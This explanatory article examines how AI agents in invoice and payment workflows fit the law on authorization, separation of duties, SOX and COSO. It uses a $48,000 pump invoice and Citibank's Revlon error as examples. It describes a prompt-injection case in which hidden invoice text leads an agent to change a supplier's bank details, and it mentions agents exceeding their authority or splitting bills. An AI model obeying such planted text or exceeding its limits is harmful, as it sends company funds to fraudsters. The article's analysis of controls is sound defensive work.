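# AI agents under securities and payments rules on authorization and separation of duties

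## What authorization and separation of duties are, and what changes when software acts

Authorization is permission for a particular transaction, or class of transactions, from someone entitled to give it. Separation of duties (also called "segregation of duties") divides a transaction's steps so that no one person or system can initiate, approve, record and check it alone. Both are old bookkeeping ideas that now appear in the law on public companies' accounts, brokers, share registers and bank payments. Most of that law developed when people did these steps themselves.

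Companies have begun to hand some of the steps to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions, such as sending a payment, with little or no human input at each step. How well the existing rules work for agents depends a good deal on what each control is meant to prevent. An ordinary supplier invoice illustrates most of this.

### One invoice for $48,000

Suppose a manufacturer needs replacement pumps. The plant manager files a request, and a buyer in the purchasing department orders the pumps from a supplier already on the company's list. The company requires the request to avoid buying things nobody needs, and it uses the list to guard against a common fraud, in which an employee invents a supplier and bills the company for nothing. An employee who could both request goods and add suppliers could commit this fraud alone, so companies usually put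 someone else in charge of the list.

The pumps arrive, the warehouse logs them, and a week later the supplier emails an invoice for $48,000. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's receipt, which accountants call a three-way match. This catches overbilling, short deliveries and duplicate invoices, since the order behind a duplicate is already closed.

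Now someone has to approve the bill. The plant manager has an approval limit of $25,000 and needs someone more senior to approve anything larger, so this bill goes to the finance director. Approval limits cap the damage that one person's bad judgment or dishonesty can do. A well-known way to evade them is to split a bill. Two invoices for $24,000 would each fall under the plant manager's limit, unless the system adds up everything billed on the same order. The protection also depends on whether the limit is a hard limit, which blocks the transaction, or only triggers a warning that a busy person can dismiss.

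To make a payment, a treasury clerk enters the wire in the bank's portal and a colleague releases it. This requirement that a second person approve what the first has prepared is called four-eyes approval, maker-checker or dual control. It catches errors such as an extra zero or a mistyped account number, and a thief on the staff would need an accomplice to get around it.

The bank authenticates the clerk with a password and a one-time code. Authentication establishes that an instruction comes from the person or system it claims to come from, but not that the person wanted this transaction. If a fraudster posing as the pump supplier emails the clerk false bank details, the clerk can log in properly, the colleague can release the wire properly, and the $48,000 will still go to the fraudster, even though every authentication check passed. A phone call to the supplier, on a number from the company's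 own files, would prevent this.

The last steps are recording and reconciliation. A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger, and at the end of the month someone who neither paid nor recorded it compares the ledger with the bank statement. Because the payer doesn't keep the ledger, they can't as easily disguise a theft as a repair bill. Reconciliation finds entries that are missing, duplicated or wrong, but only after the money has gone. It would miss the fraud with the changed bank details because the ledger and the statement would match exactly, so the company would find out when the real supplier asked about its money.

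Separation of duties raises the number of people who must be dishonest or careless at the same time for fraud to succeed. It relies on them being different people, with different knowledge and each with a job to lose. It does not make fraud impossible, since two people can always collude.

### The same invoice with an AI agent in the chain

An AI agent accepts "a goal rather than a discrete operation", in the words of *AI Agents are not ready*, and breaks that goal into subtasks. Asked to get the pump invoice ready for payment, it might open the email, extract the amount, find the order, detect that the warehouse logged eleven pumps instead of twelve, write to the supplier about the shortfall and queue a corrected payment.

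Firms are already planning for something close to this. The accounting firm KPMG, in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), describes one AI agent that performs the three-way match. It also describes a larger arrangement in which an "orchestrator" assigns matching, research into discrepancies and messages to the supplier to several specialized AI agents, then sends the result for final approval. Related products are on the market. The software company BlackLine put AI agents for preparing accounts on general sale in July 2026 (Fulmore, *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, 2026). Vendors still market such tools with a human signing off at the end.

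To do any of this, the AI agent needs credentials, either a user name and password or a digital key that other software accepts in their place. A company can give the agent its own identity, with permissions to match. It can also let the agent use an employee's login, in which case the agent's actions are logged under the employee's name, or a service account, which is a login for software that several programs may share. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail because nobody can tell afterwards which program did what. A single identity with many permissions can also undermine separation of duties. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Uniqus, gives an example where the company is collecting money: a single system identity that can propose, justify and post a credit to a customer combines duties that should be kept separate. The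 same is true of an identity that can match the pump invoice, edit the supplier's bank details and release the wire.

Companies have automated invoice processing for decades. An older program might pay any bill under $5,000 where the three documents agree to within 2 percent. An auditor can read that rule, test it, and be fairly confident about the next thousand invoices, because the same input gives the same output. An AI agent may treat the same invoice differently on two days, and a new version of the underlying model can change its behavior even if nobody at the company has changed a setting. Greg Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents may act beyond the authority the user gave or meant to give, and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. Agents also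 lack tacit knowledge. A clerk with ten years' experience may know that a particular supplier would never change banks without a phone call, but an agent has that information only if someone wrote it down.

An AI agent can also work across several systems at once. That is much of its appeal, but it can weaken separation of duties, which often depended on giving staff access to different systems. Purchasing staff, for example, had no login for the bank portal, and treasury staff could not edit the supplier list. An orchestrated workflow can combine such roles in one process. In KPMG's view, splitting the work among several AI agents restores less separation than it seems to if they all run on the same model, since one flaw then affects every agent. Whether a checker built on a different model would be independent enough is harder to judge. One AI agent may also accept another's wrong output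 because checking it was not part of its task.

The older program takes a number from a field marked "total" and ignores the rest of the page, whereas an AI agent reads the whole invoice. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, as text, and has no dependable way of telling them apart. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material that the AI agent reads, such as an invoice or web page, to make it follow an outsider's instructions. On the pump invoice, the text could be a line in white type on a white background, invisible to a human reader, stating that the supplier has moved banks, that the finance director has already approved the change, and that the supplier record needs updating before payment.

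The damage depends almost entirely on the AI agent's permissions. If the agent can only propose payments, the attack produces a bad proposal, and a person who compares the account number with the company's own records has a decent chance of catching it. If the agent can also change supplier records, that comparison is useless because the record now holds the fraudster's number. If it can release wires too, the fraudster gets the money. Authentication doesn't help in any of these cases, because the instruction does come from the company's AI agent, using the company's real credentials.

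### Whose act it is in law

When a human employee sends a wrong payment, courts can draw on centuries of agency law, which governs what happens when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). US courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its definition, the principal and the agent must both agree to the arrangement, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything. Both parties must also be legal persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

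The Restatement states in a 2006 comment, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is therefore not an agent in law and is closer to a tool such as a fax machine. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but thinks it is open to argument, because the Restatement cites only one article in support and several scholars would treat a computer like a human agent where a principal uses it like one. The quoted sentence also begins with "at present", which leaves room for the view to change. Kolt also suggests a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

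Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as an instrument affects whether a company is bound by its mistakes. Suppose a human buyer with instructions to order $48,000 of pumps orders $480,000 worth. The company may escape the contract if the buyer had neither actual authority for the order nor apparent authority, meaning that nothing the company did gave the supplier reason to believe the buyer was authorized. If an AI agent placed the order and were treated as an instrument, the company could not argue that it had exceeded its authority, so the company would more likely be bound, as it would be after a spreadsheet error. How courts will treat software that learns and acts on its own remains uncertain, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges. The paper proposes a technical way for outsiders to confirm automatically that an AI agent has its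 principal's permission, so that they need not rely on appearances.

US statutes allow software to bind its user to a contract. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. West Virginia's version, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, or E-SIGN, also protects contracts made through electronic agents, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Its definition of an electronic agent, in the text that OpenJurist publishes, covers a program that acts "without review or action by an individual at the time", which describes an AI agent fairly well.

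But these laws are about contracts, and a valid contract is not the same as a properly approved payment. The uniform Act also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model state law on commercial dealings, but not its parts on sales and leases. So the Act covers the order for the pumps but not the $48,000 wire that pays for them.

An AI agent's acts therefore count as the acts of some person or firm. In practice they almost have to, because AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes in *Agentic AI Part II*. Regulators have taken the same position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. According to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers whether the firm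 built the system or bought it.

Attribution determines who pays when something goes wrong, but it is less useful where a rule specifies who must approve. US statutes commonly define "person" to include companies, so where a rule requires a person's approval, the firm could arguably be the person and the AI agent its means of acting. That reading is much harder to support where a rule requires an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. Some rules also require the human to hold a particular qualification, as with the registered principals who supervise staff at US brokerages. Signatures raise a similar difficulty. Under E-SIGN, an electronic signature is one that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". If an AI agent approves the pump invoice, that intent would have to come from the finance director, who set the limits last spring and has never seen the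 invoice.

### How much financial firms let AI agents do

The best recent figures come from a UK survey of 196 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. The detailed questions on AI agents were answered by 105 firms. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one kind of use.

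| What the AI agent may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% amounts to roughly two firms. The other 98% do not necessarily have a human approve every action. Close to half the firms had some kind of AI agent that carries out actions within preset rules, and such an agent may well act without anyone reviewing each action. The more relevant figure for payments and securities is that no more than 9% expected to use AI agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Large US firms seem to be in a similar position on trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide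 trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report that 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) relays in Chinese.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. These figures give a very different impression from the UK survey, probably in large part because "autonomy" could cover anything from the second row of the table downward. The UK survey is more useful here because it separates the levels, but it is small, the firms reported on themselves, and its results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole industry.

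The Mills Review, a July 2026 report for the FCA, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, it expects consumer finance firms to sort tasks by risk, with more automation where a task is routine or easy to reverse and stronger controls where the sums are large. Firms then have to decide whether a person approves an action beforehand, watches the work as it runs, or reviews only exceptions. For the pump invoice, this sorting would allow more automation in drafting the payment and put stronger controls on sending the wire. Anyone can delete a draft payment of $48,000, but getting a wire back may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

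## Two approvals on one payment: Citibank's Revlon error and the AI checker

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics maker Revlon, but it also sent them roughly $894 million of its own money. It then needed their goodwill to get the money back. Three people had approved the payment, and all three misunderstood the same thing about the bank's software. Two AI agents that check each other's work could fail in much the same way.

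### Three approvals and one misunderstanding

Revlon had taken out a seven-year loan in 2016, and Citibank's job was to collect Revlon's payments and pass them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one, so Revlon had to pay them interest up to that day. Revlon found it simpler to pay every lender interest then too. None of the lenders was supposed to receive any principal, which was not due until 2023.

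*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit federal appeals court's decision in the dispute that followed, describes how staff handled this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which made the software pay every lender's interest. Staff then had to direct the $894 million to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank. Otherwise Flexcube would send the money out, because the vast majority of wires Citibank processed with the software went to outsiders.

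To keep the money from leaving the bank, staff had to follow the bank's manual and enter the wash account in three fields on the screen: "principal" (the sum borrowed), "front" and "fund". The employee who prepared the payment filled in only the first. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that this employee and both reviewers believed one field was enough.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment and a "checker", the maker's team manager, reviewed it. Both worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India. The "approver" was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. A second person seldom repeats a typing slip, but here the maker had entered the payment as intended, and the reviewers mistakenly believed that the screen was correct.

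Flexcube displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount. The staff expected some money to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to suspect an error. A hard limit might have done better. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so a control that blocked any payout larger than the money received would have stopped the wires, even if nobody at the bank understood the three fields.

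Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. The group had reason to worry about manual entry, and a trader's input error also cost it money in 2022. In the Revlon case, though, the step that did the damage was already automatic, because the software sent the money by default.

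### Two years in court

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders sent back their share, but the investment managers acting for others refused to return about $500 million. In February 2021 Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it. Someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it, but New York's "discharge for value" rule lets some creditors keep money that pays a real debt if they didn't know of the mistake when they received it.

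The appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. It held that the exception did not apply because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment and had notice of the mistake. The payment was suspicious because a deeply insolvent company does not usually repay a loan three years early. Investors thought Revlon was in that position, so lenders were selling their shares of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value. About twenty hours after the wires, a bank acting for nearly all of the managers who kept the money filed a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent by up to $1.71 billion.

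The outcome depended on what the lenders knew and what Revlon owed them at the time. Citibank's three approvals did not help it get the money back. Loeb & Loeb (2022) recount that after the first ruling, banks and their lawyers began adding clauses to loan agreements that require lenders to return erroneous payments. These clauses help when the recipient is a known lender with a contract, but they would not help the manufacturer in the pump example, whose $48,000 went to a fraudster.

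### What four-eyes rules require

Citibank's six-eye procedure was its own. EU and UK financial regulators require separation of duties without setting a number of approvals for each payment. (Business customers often agree to dual control in their contract with the bank.)

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines that national supervisors apply to banks across the EU. Under these guidelines, a bank should establish "adequate segregation of duties", for example by "entrusting conflicting activities within the processing of transactions" to "different persons". The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) proposes changes to the guidelines but keeps that wording. Many of the changes reflect new EU banking law, according to the EBA's notice of the consultation. One is that each senior manager should have a documented statement of their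 role and duties, which should at least make it easier to establish who is accountable for an AI agent's work.

The UK text is more specific. In *SYSC 5 Employees, agents and other relevant persons*, a chapter of the FCA's handbook, the binding rule requires only that a firm's senior personnel define arrangements for segregating duties. The accompanying guidance says firms should normally ensure that "no single individual has unrestricted authority" to do all of four things: initiate a transaction, bind the firm, make payments and account for the transaction. A firm with too few staff to separate these duties fully should have other controls to compensate, such as frequent review by senior managers.

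Neither passage explicitly requires the checker to be human, although the drafters almost certainly assumed it. The EBA's paragraph also mentions the physical separation of departments, which is a measure for people in offices. Elsewhere the same document uses "natural person" for an employee accused of a breach, so plain "persons" may well include companies, such as an outside firm that processes payments. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company. If a bank has one AI agent make a payment and another check it, the bank has entrusted both steps to its own software, and it is hard to identify two different persons in that arrangement. The bank could reply that a different employee is responsible for each agent, which is a better answer if neither employee can alter the other's agent.

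The UK wording has a more obvious gap. An AI agent is not an individual, so on a literal reading one agent could initiate, commit, pay and record without any individual holding all four powers. That would defeat the purpose of the guidance, which is partly to ensure that nobody is "completely free to commit a firm's assets". On a more sensible reading, an employee who can rewrite the agent's instructions and raise its limits arguably has, through it, the unrestricted authority that the FCA advises against. So a firm needs to look at who can change the agent as well as what the agent can do.

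### Maker, checker or both

An AI agent fits most easily into the maker's role, where it prepares the payment and a person approves it. The firm then has at least as much human review as it had with older invoice software. With a human maker and an AI checker, a firm probably still follows the UK guidance, because the person who starts the payment cannot finish it alone. This arrangement fits the EBA wording less well, because only one person takes part in the transaction. A cautious bank would add a human reviewer for at least the larger payments.

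Using AI for both roles has the least support in the texts, although neither passage prohibits it outright. Two AI agents with different credentials and instructions are easier to defend than one that approves its own proposals, because they would stop some errors and neither could move money alone. The second agent adds less protection the more often it would repeat the first one's mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

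Researchers have measured this for language models, mostly with exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. For the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

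Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore not get two independent opinions. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for marking others. The marking models overrated models weaker than themselves, because they passed any wrong answer that matched their own. An AI checker that works out the right payment and compares it with the maker's would have the same weakness.

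Adding more models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

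More recent models show the pattern too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in June 2026. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, whereas the correlation between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

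Choosing models from different families is the obvious remedy, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to show why it is a weak one. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

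If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both accept 0.5% of false claims. At worst, if the better checker's errors are all shared, both accept 5%. In the team's tests on 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one method of reading the models' internal activity. With those values, the formula gives a drop in the joint error rate from about 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the rate for independent checkers. The gain in the actual data was smaller and inconsistent, because the accuracy of the two models mattered more than their family.

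A firm might instead have the AI checker refer anything it is unsure about to a human. This catches some errors, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a very small sample, that models from two providers both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

None of these tests involved payments. Matching an invoice against an order is easier than competition mathematics, and the correct figure is usually somewhere in the documents, so shared errors may well be rarer. The evidence is more relevant to judgment calls, such as whether a supplier's reason for changing banks is plausible. Two models that learned from much the same text could make the same mistake in those judgments, as the three colleagues did when they all misunderstood Flexcube in the same way.

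### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a maker errs on 2% of payments, or 200 in every 10,000. If a checker whose mistakes are independent of the maker's misses 10% of those errors, 20 get through, or 0.2% of all payments.

Now suppose that 60% of the errors fall in a blind spot that maker and checker share. (This figure is illustrative and unrelated to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured.) The checker passes all 120 of those errors. It still catches nine in ten of the other 80, so it misses 8. In total, 128 errors get through, or 1.28% of payments, which is more than six times as many as before.

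| Who checks the 200 errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| An independent checker who misses 10% | 20 |
| A checker who shares the blind spot and misses 10% of the rest | 128 |
| Two such checkers, one after the other | about 121 |
| An independent checker who misses 30% | 60 |

The third row is roughly Citibank's situation. Another approver with the same blind spot catches only about seven more errors, even though that approver's other misses are independent of the first's. The last row is more encouraging for human reviewers, since even a fairly careless one who misses 30% of errors lets through fewer than half as many as an otherwise careful reviewer who shares the maker's blind spot.

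### People who check an AI agent's work

The table treats the human reviewer as independent, with some reason. People have different experience and remember different things, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

But a reviewer who sees the AI agent's answer first may adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first set were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced,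 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

A second human does not necessarily fix this. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) put people in a flight simulator, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The crews were just as likely as the solo participants to miss events that the aid failed to flag and to follow its incorrect instructions. Training about the problem made participants less likely to follow incorrect instructions but no less likely to miss unflagged events.

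The problem is probably worse for payments than in either experiment, because wrong proposals are likely to be rarer. If an AI maker is wrong on 2% of payments, the reviewer sees 49 good proposals for every bad one, and has much less reason for suspicion than a radiologist who received a wrong suggestion nearly a third of the time. A reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen lets through every error the agent makes. Having the reviewer read the invoice and the supplier's file before seeing the proposed payment should help, but it takes longer, and saving time is usually the reason for using an AI agent.

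### An AI checker reads every item

The best argument for letting an AI agent check payments is that it can read every one, together with the order and the contract behind it, and check the last as carefully as the first. A clerk with 400 payments to release before the bank's cutoff will not read them all properly. An AI checker might have caught the Revlon error if someone had given it the Flexcube manual and told it to compare each field.

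With the same figures, suppose a human reviewer catches 90% of errors in the payments they read but reads only half of them. Of the 200 errors, 110 get through, not much better than the 128 for the AI checker with a blind spot. If the reviewer reads fewer than 40% of the payments, as many real reviewers may, the AI checker does better. It is therefore unfair to compare an AI checker with an ideal human one, and a firm should first find out how well its present approvers do, for instance by slipping a few deliberately wrong payments into the queue.

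Reading every payment carefully does not shrink the blind spot, so the AI checker still passes all 120 of those payments. Its errors also tend to repeat, whereas a tired clerk's are scattered. If a certain kind of invoice fools both AI agents once, it will probably fool them again, and a fraudster who discovers this can send more. Prompt injection is the clearest example, because hidden text that misleads the maker may also mislead a checker that reads the same invoice.

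For this reason, giving the checker different information probably matters more than giving it a different model. If an AI checker never sees the invoice and only compares the account number on the payment with a supplier record that the maker cannot edit, hidden text in the invoice cannot affect it. Ordinary software can do that comparison just as well. It could also have compared the $7.8 million that Revlon sent with the roughly $900 million about to leave Citibank.

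## An AI agent in the accounts department: internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A publicly traded US company must have controls over its payments and its books, whether or not it is a bank. Its chief executive must vouch for them, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. These duties stay the same when an AI agent takes over tasks in the accounts department, but some of the usual ways of meeting them no longer work.

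### General and specific authorization

The oldest of the duties is in section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act. A company must keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. It must also have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", that the company records them well enough to prepare proper accounts, that access to assets requires the same kind of authorization, and that someone compares the books with the actual assets at reasonable intervals.

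The Act does not define "general" and "specific". Accountants usually take a specific authorization to cover one transaction, such as the finance director's approval of the $48,000 pump invoice. A general authorization covers a class of transactions, such as a policy of reordering any part that runs low. Management could therefore adopt a policy that lets the payables system approve any invoice up to $50,000 that matches an order and a warehouse receipt. Payments under that policy would have management's authorization even if no human looked at them, because the section does not require a person to approve each one.

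The conditions in such a policy matter as much as the dollar limit. In a non-AI case that JD Supra describes, a company's board had authorized share buybacks only under trading plans that complied with a rule on insider trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered the plans deficient, found that the company had no reasonably designed procedure for checking them against the rule, and therefore held that it had violated the internal accounting controls provision. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that pays a $30,000 invoice with no warehouse receipt has exceeded its authorization, although the sum is well under the limit. The company also needs a way to check for the receipt without relying on the agent.

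Lawyers disagree about how broadly the SEC can apply this provision. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* argues that the agency applies it well beyond accounting controls, with little support in the text or the legislative history. The dispute hardly affects supplier payments, which are an accounting matter under any interpretation.

The Act requires only as much assurance from internal controls as "prudent officials" would want when managing their own affairs. It is stricter with individuals, who may not "knowingly circumvent" the controls. An employee who tells an AI agent to split a bill so that each half stays under the agent's limit breaks that rule. If the agent splits the bill unprompted, it is hard to say that anyone knowingly circumvented the controls, and the SEC would probably have to argue that the company's controls were inadequate.

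### Certification, assessment and the auditor's opinion

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made executives answer for these controls. Section 302, reprinted by Justia, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's periodic reports and confirm that they are responsible for its internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404, set out in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires every annual report to include management's own assessment of internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give a company reasonable assurance that its accounts are reliable. The assessment covers the controls as of the last day of the fiscal year. Section 404 also requires the auditor's opinion at larger companies.

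Auditors form that opinion under *AS 2201*, a 2007 standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. They look for material weaknesses, which are deficiencies that, alone or in combination, leave a "reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A company with any material weakness cannot call its controls effective, even if no misstatement has occurred.

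A $50,000 limit may therefore give less assurance than it seems to. Auditors judge a weakness's severity partly by the total value of the transactions exposed to it. If an AI agent handles 10,000 invoices a year at an average of $9,000, that total is $90 million. An AI agent's errors also tend to repeat. In *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, Chaudhry and Saxena (2026) describe a scenario, based on patterns they have seen among clients, in which an AI agent uses last month's exchange rates to reconcile accounts between subsidiaries. It posts 2,300 entries in three days and overstates one subsidiary by $12 million. Another subsidiary is understated by the same amount, so the group's total is still correct and nobody notices the error until the subsidiaries prepare their own accounts.

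AS 2201 is awkward to apply to AI agents because it assumes that either a person or a conventional program performs each control. The auditor has to establish that a person performing a control has the "necessary authority and competence". An automated control needs no such check, and the standard generally treats it as lower risk if the company controls access and changes to the software. That presumption makes sense for a program that gives the same answer every time, but an auditor who applied it to an AI agent would probably test too little. The auditor would do better to assess the competence of the employee responsible for the AI agent and to sample the agent's work much as they would a new clerk's.

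The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood (2026) in *PCAOB's Logothetis*. His view concerns auditors more than the AI agents that keep their clients' books. Chaudhry and Saxena report second-hand that the PCAOB has signaled it will examine more closely how auditors evaluate clients' AI in its 2026 inspections.

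### COSO's guidance on generative AI

SEC rules require management to assess its controls against a recognized framework. Most US companies use the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. On February 23, 2026, COSO released guidance for all kinds of organizations on applying its framework to generative AI, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). The guidance is not law, but it will probably influence what auditors expect, because management and auditors already measure controls against the underlying framework.

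COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, with more human checking where the risk is higher. Companies should keep the people who configure an AI system apart from those who approve its output. They should also manage prompts and thresholds like any other controlled setting, with a version history and a documented approval for each change.

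The most useful part for a finance department is the definition of reliance, under which a company relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager then approves the posting "using only the AI output". The company is relying on AI in this case, even though a human approved every entry. It would not be relying on AI if the manager repeated the match, on every item or on a sample, and documented the review.

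A company that relies on AI has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Under this definition of reliance, the human sign-off included in many accounting products does not by itself exempt the company from any of these requirements. The definition is arguably too lenient about samples, because a manager who repeats the match on 5% of items still depends on the AI system for the other 95%, and COSO sets no minimum sample size.

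The accounting firm EY reads COSO's guidance as requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments. The guidance itself is milder. COSO asks for documentation in proportion to the significance of the use and warns against documenting so much that the efficiency is lost. COSO also accepts that an AI agent may post entries that no human has seen. In its example, an AI agent that reconciles accounts posts an item automatically if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of new postings is then checked.

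### One AI agent with four powers

Suppose the pump manufacturer is a public company and lets a single AI agent match invoices, change suppliers' bank details, approve bills up to $50,000 and post the journal entries. The agent can now approve the $48,000 invoice alone. If the invoice contains hidden text with a fraudster's account number, the agent could change the supplier's record, approve the bill and enter it in the ledger as paid. The accounts would then be wrong, because the company would still owe the supplier.

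An auditor would probably start with access. They would accept an AI agent with its own identity, only the permissions it needs and a $50,000 limit enforced by the accounting software. A limit written only in the agent's instructions is not a hard limit, because a mistake or a prompt injection could bypass it. The auditor would also object if the agent used an employee's login. KPMG advises companies to treat AI agents as privileged users, with traceable actions and a way for humans to shut them down.

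Of the four powers, the power to change bank details is the worst to combine with approval, and an auditor would almost certainly reject that combination. AS 2201 lets a small company use alternative controls if it has too few accounting staff to separate duties, but a manufacturer that chose to merge the duties in software can hardly claim the same excuse. Uniqus recommends that the AI agent that processes invoices be unable to edit supplier records. Under its recommendations, a change of bank details would wait for independent verification, and any attempt by an AI agent to make one would trigger an alert.

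Combining matching, approving and posting is easier to defend, because older invoice software has long done all three under a general authorization. But the AI agent also decides whether its own match is good enough, which is a problem. An auditor would be much more comfortable if an ordinary program that the AI agent could not alter compared the amounts on the invoice, order and receipt before anything reached the ledger. The AI agent would still save a lot of work by reading the invoices, finding the right orders and writing to suppliers about missing pumps.

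Next, the auditor would look at changes. For ordinary software, auditors pick a few changes and ask to see the request, the test results and the approval by someone other than the programmer. They would ask for the same records for changes to an AI agent's prompt. Uniqus describes an untracked prompt edit as "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". An auditor would therefore reject letting payables staff reword the prompt whenever they like.

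An AI agent that keeps a memory of corrections can change its behavior without anyone intending it. For example, a clerk who approves unexpected freight charges three times may teach it to accept freight charges that nobody ordered. Uniqus advises companies to define what such feedback may change automatically, to prevent it from changing limits and thresholds, and to repeat their tests regularly.

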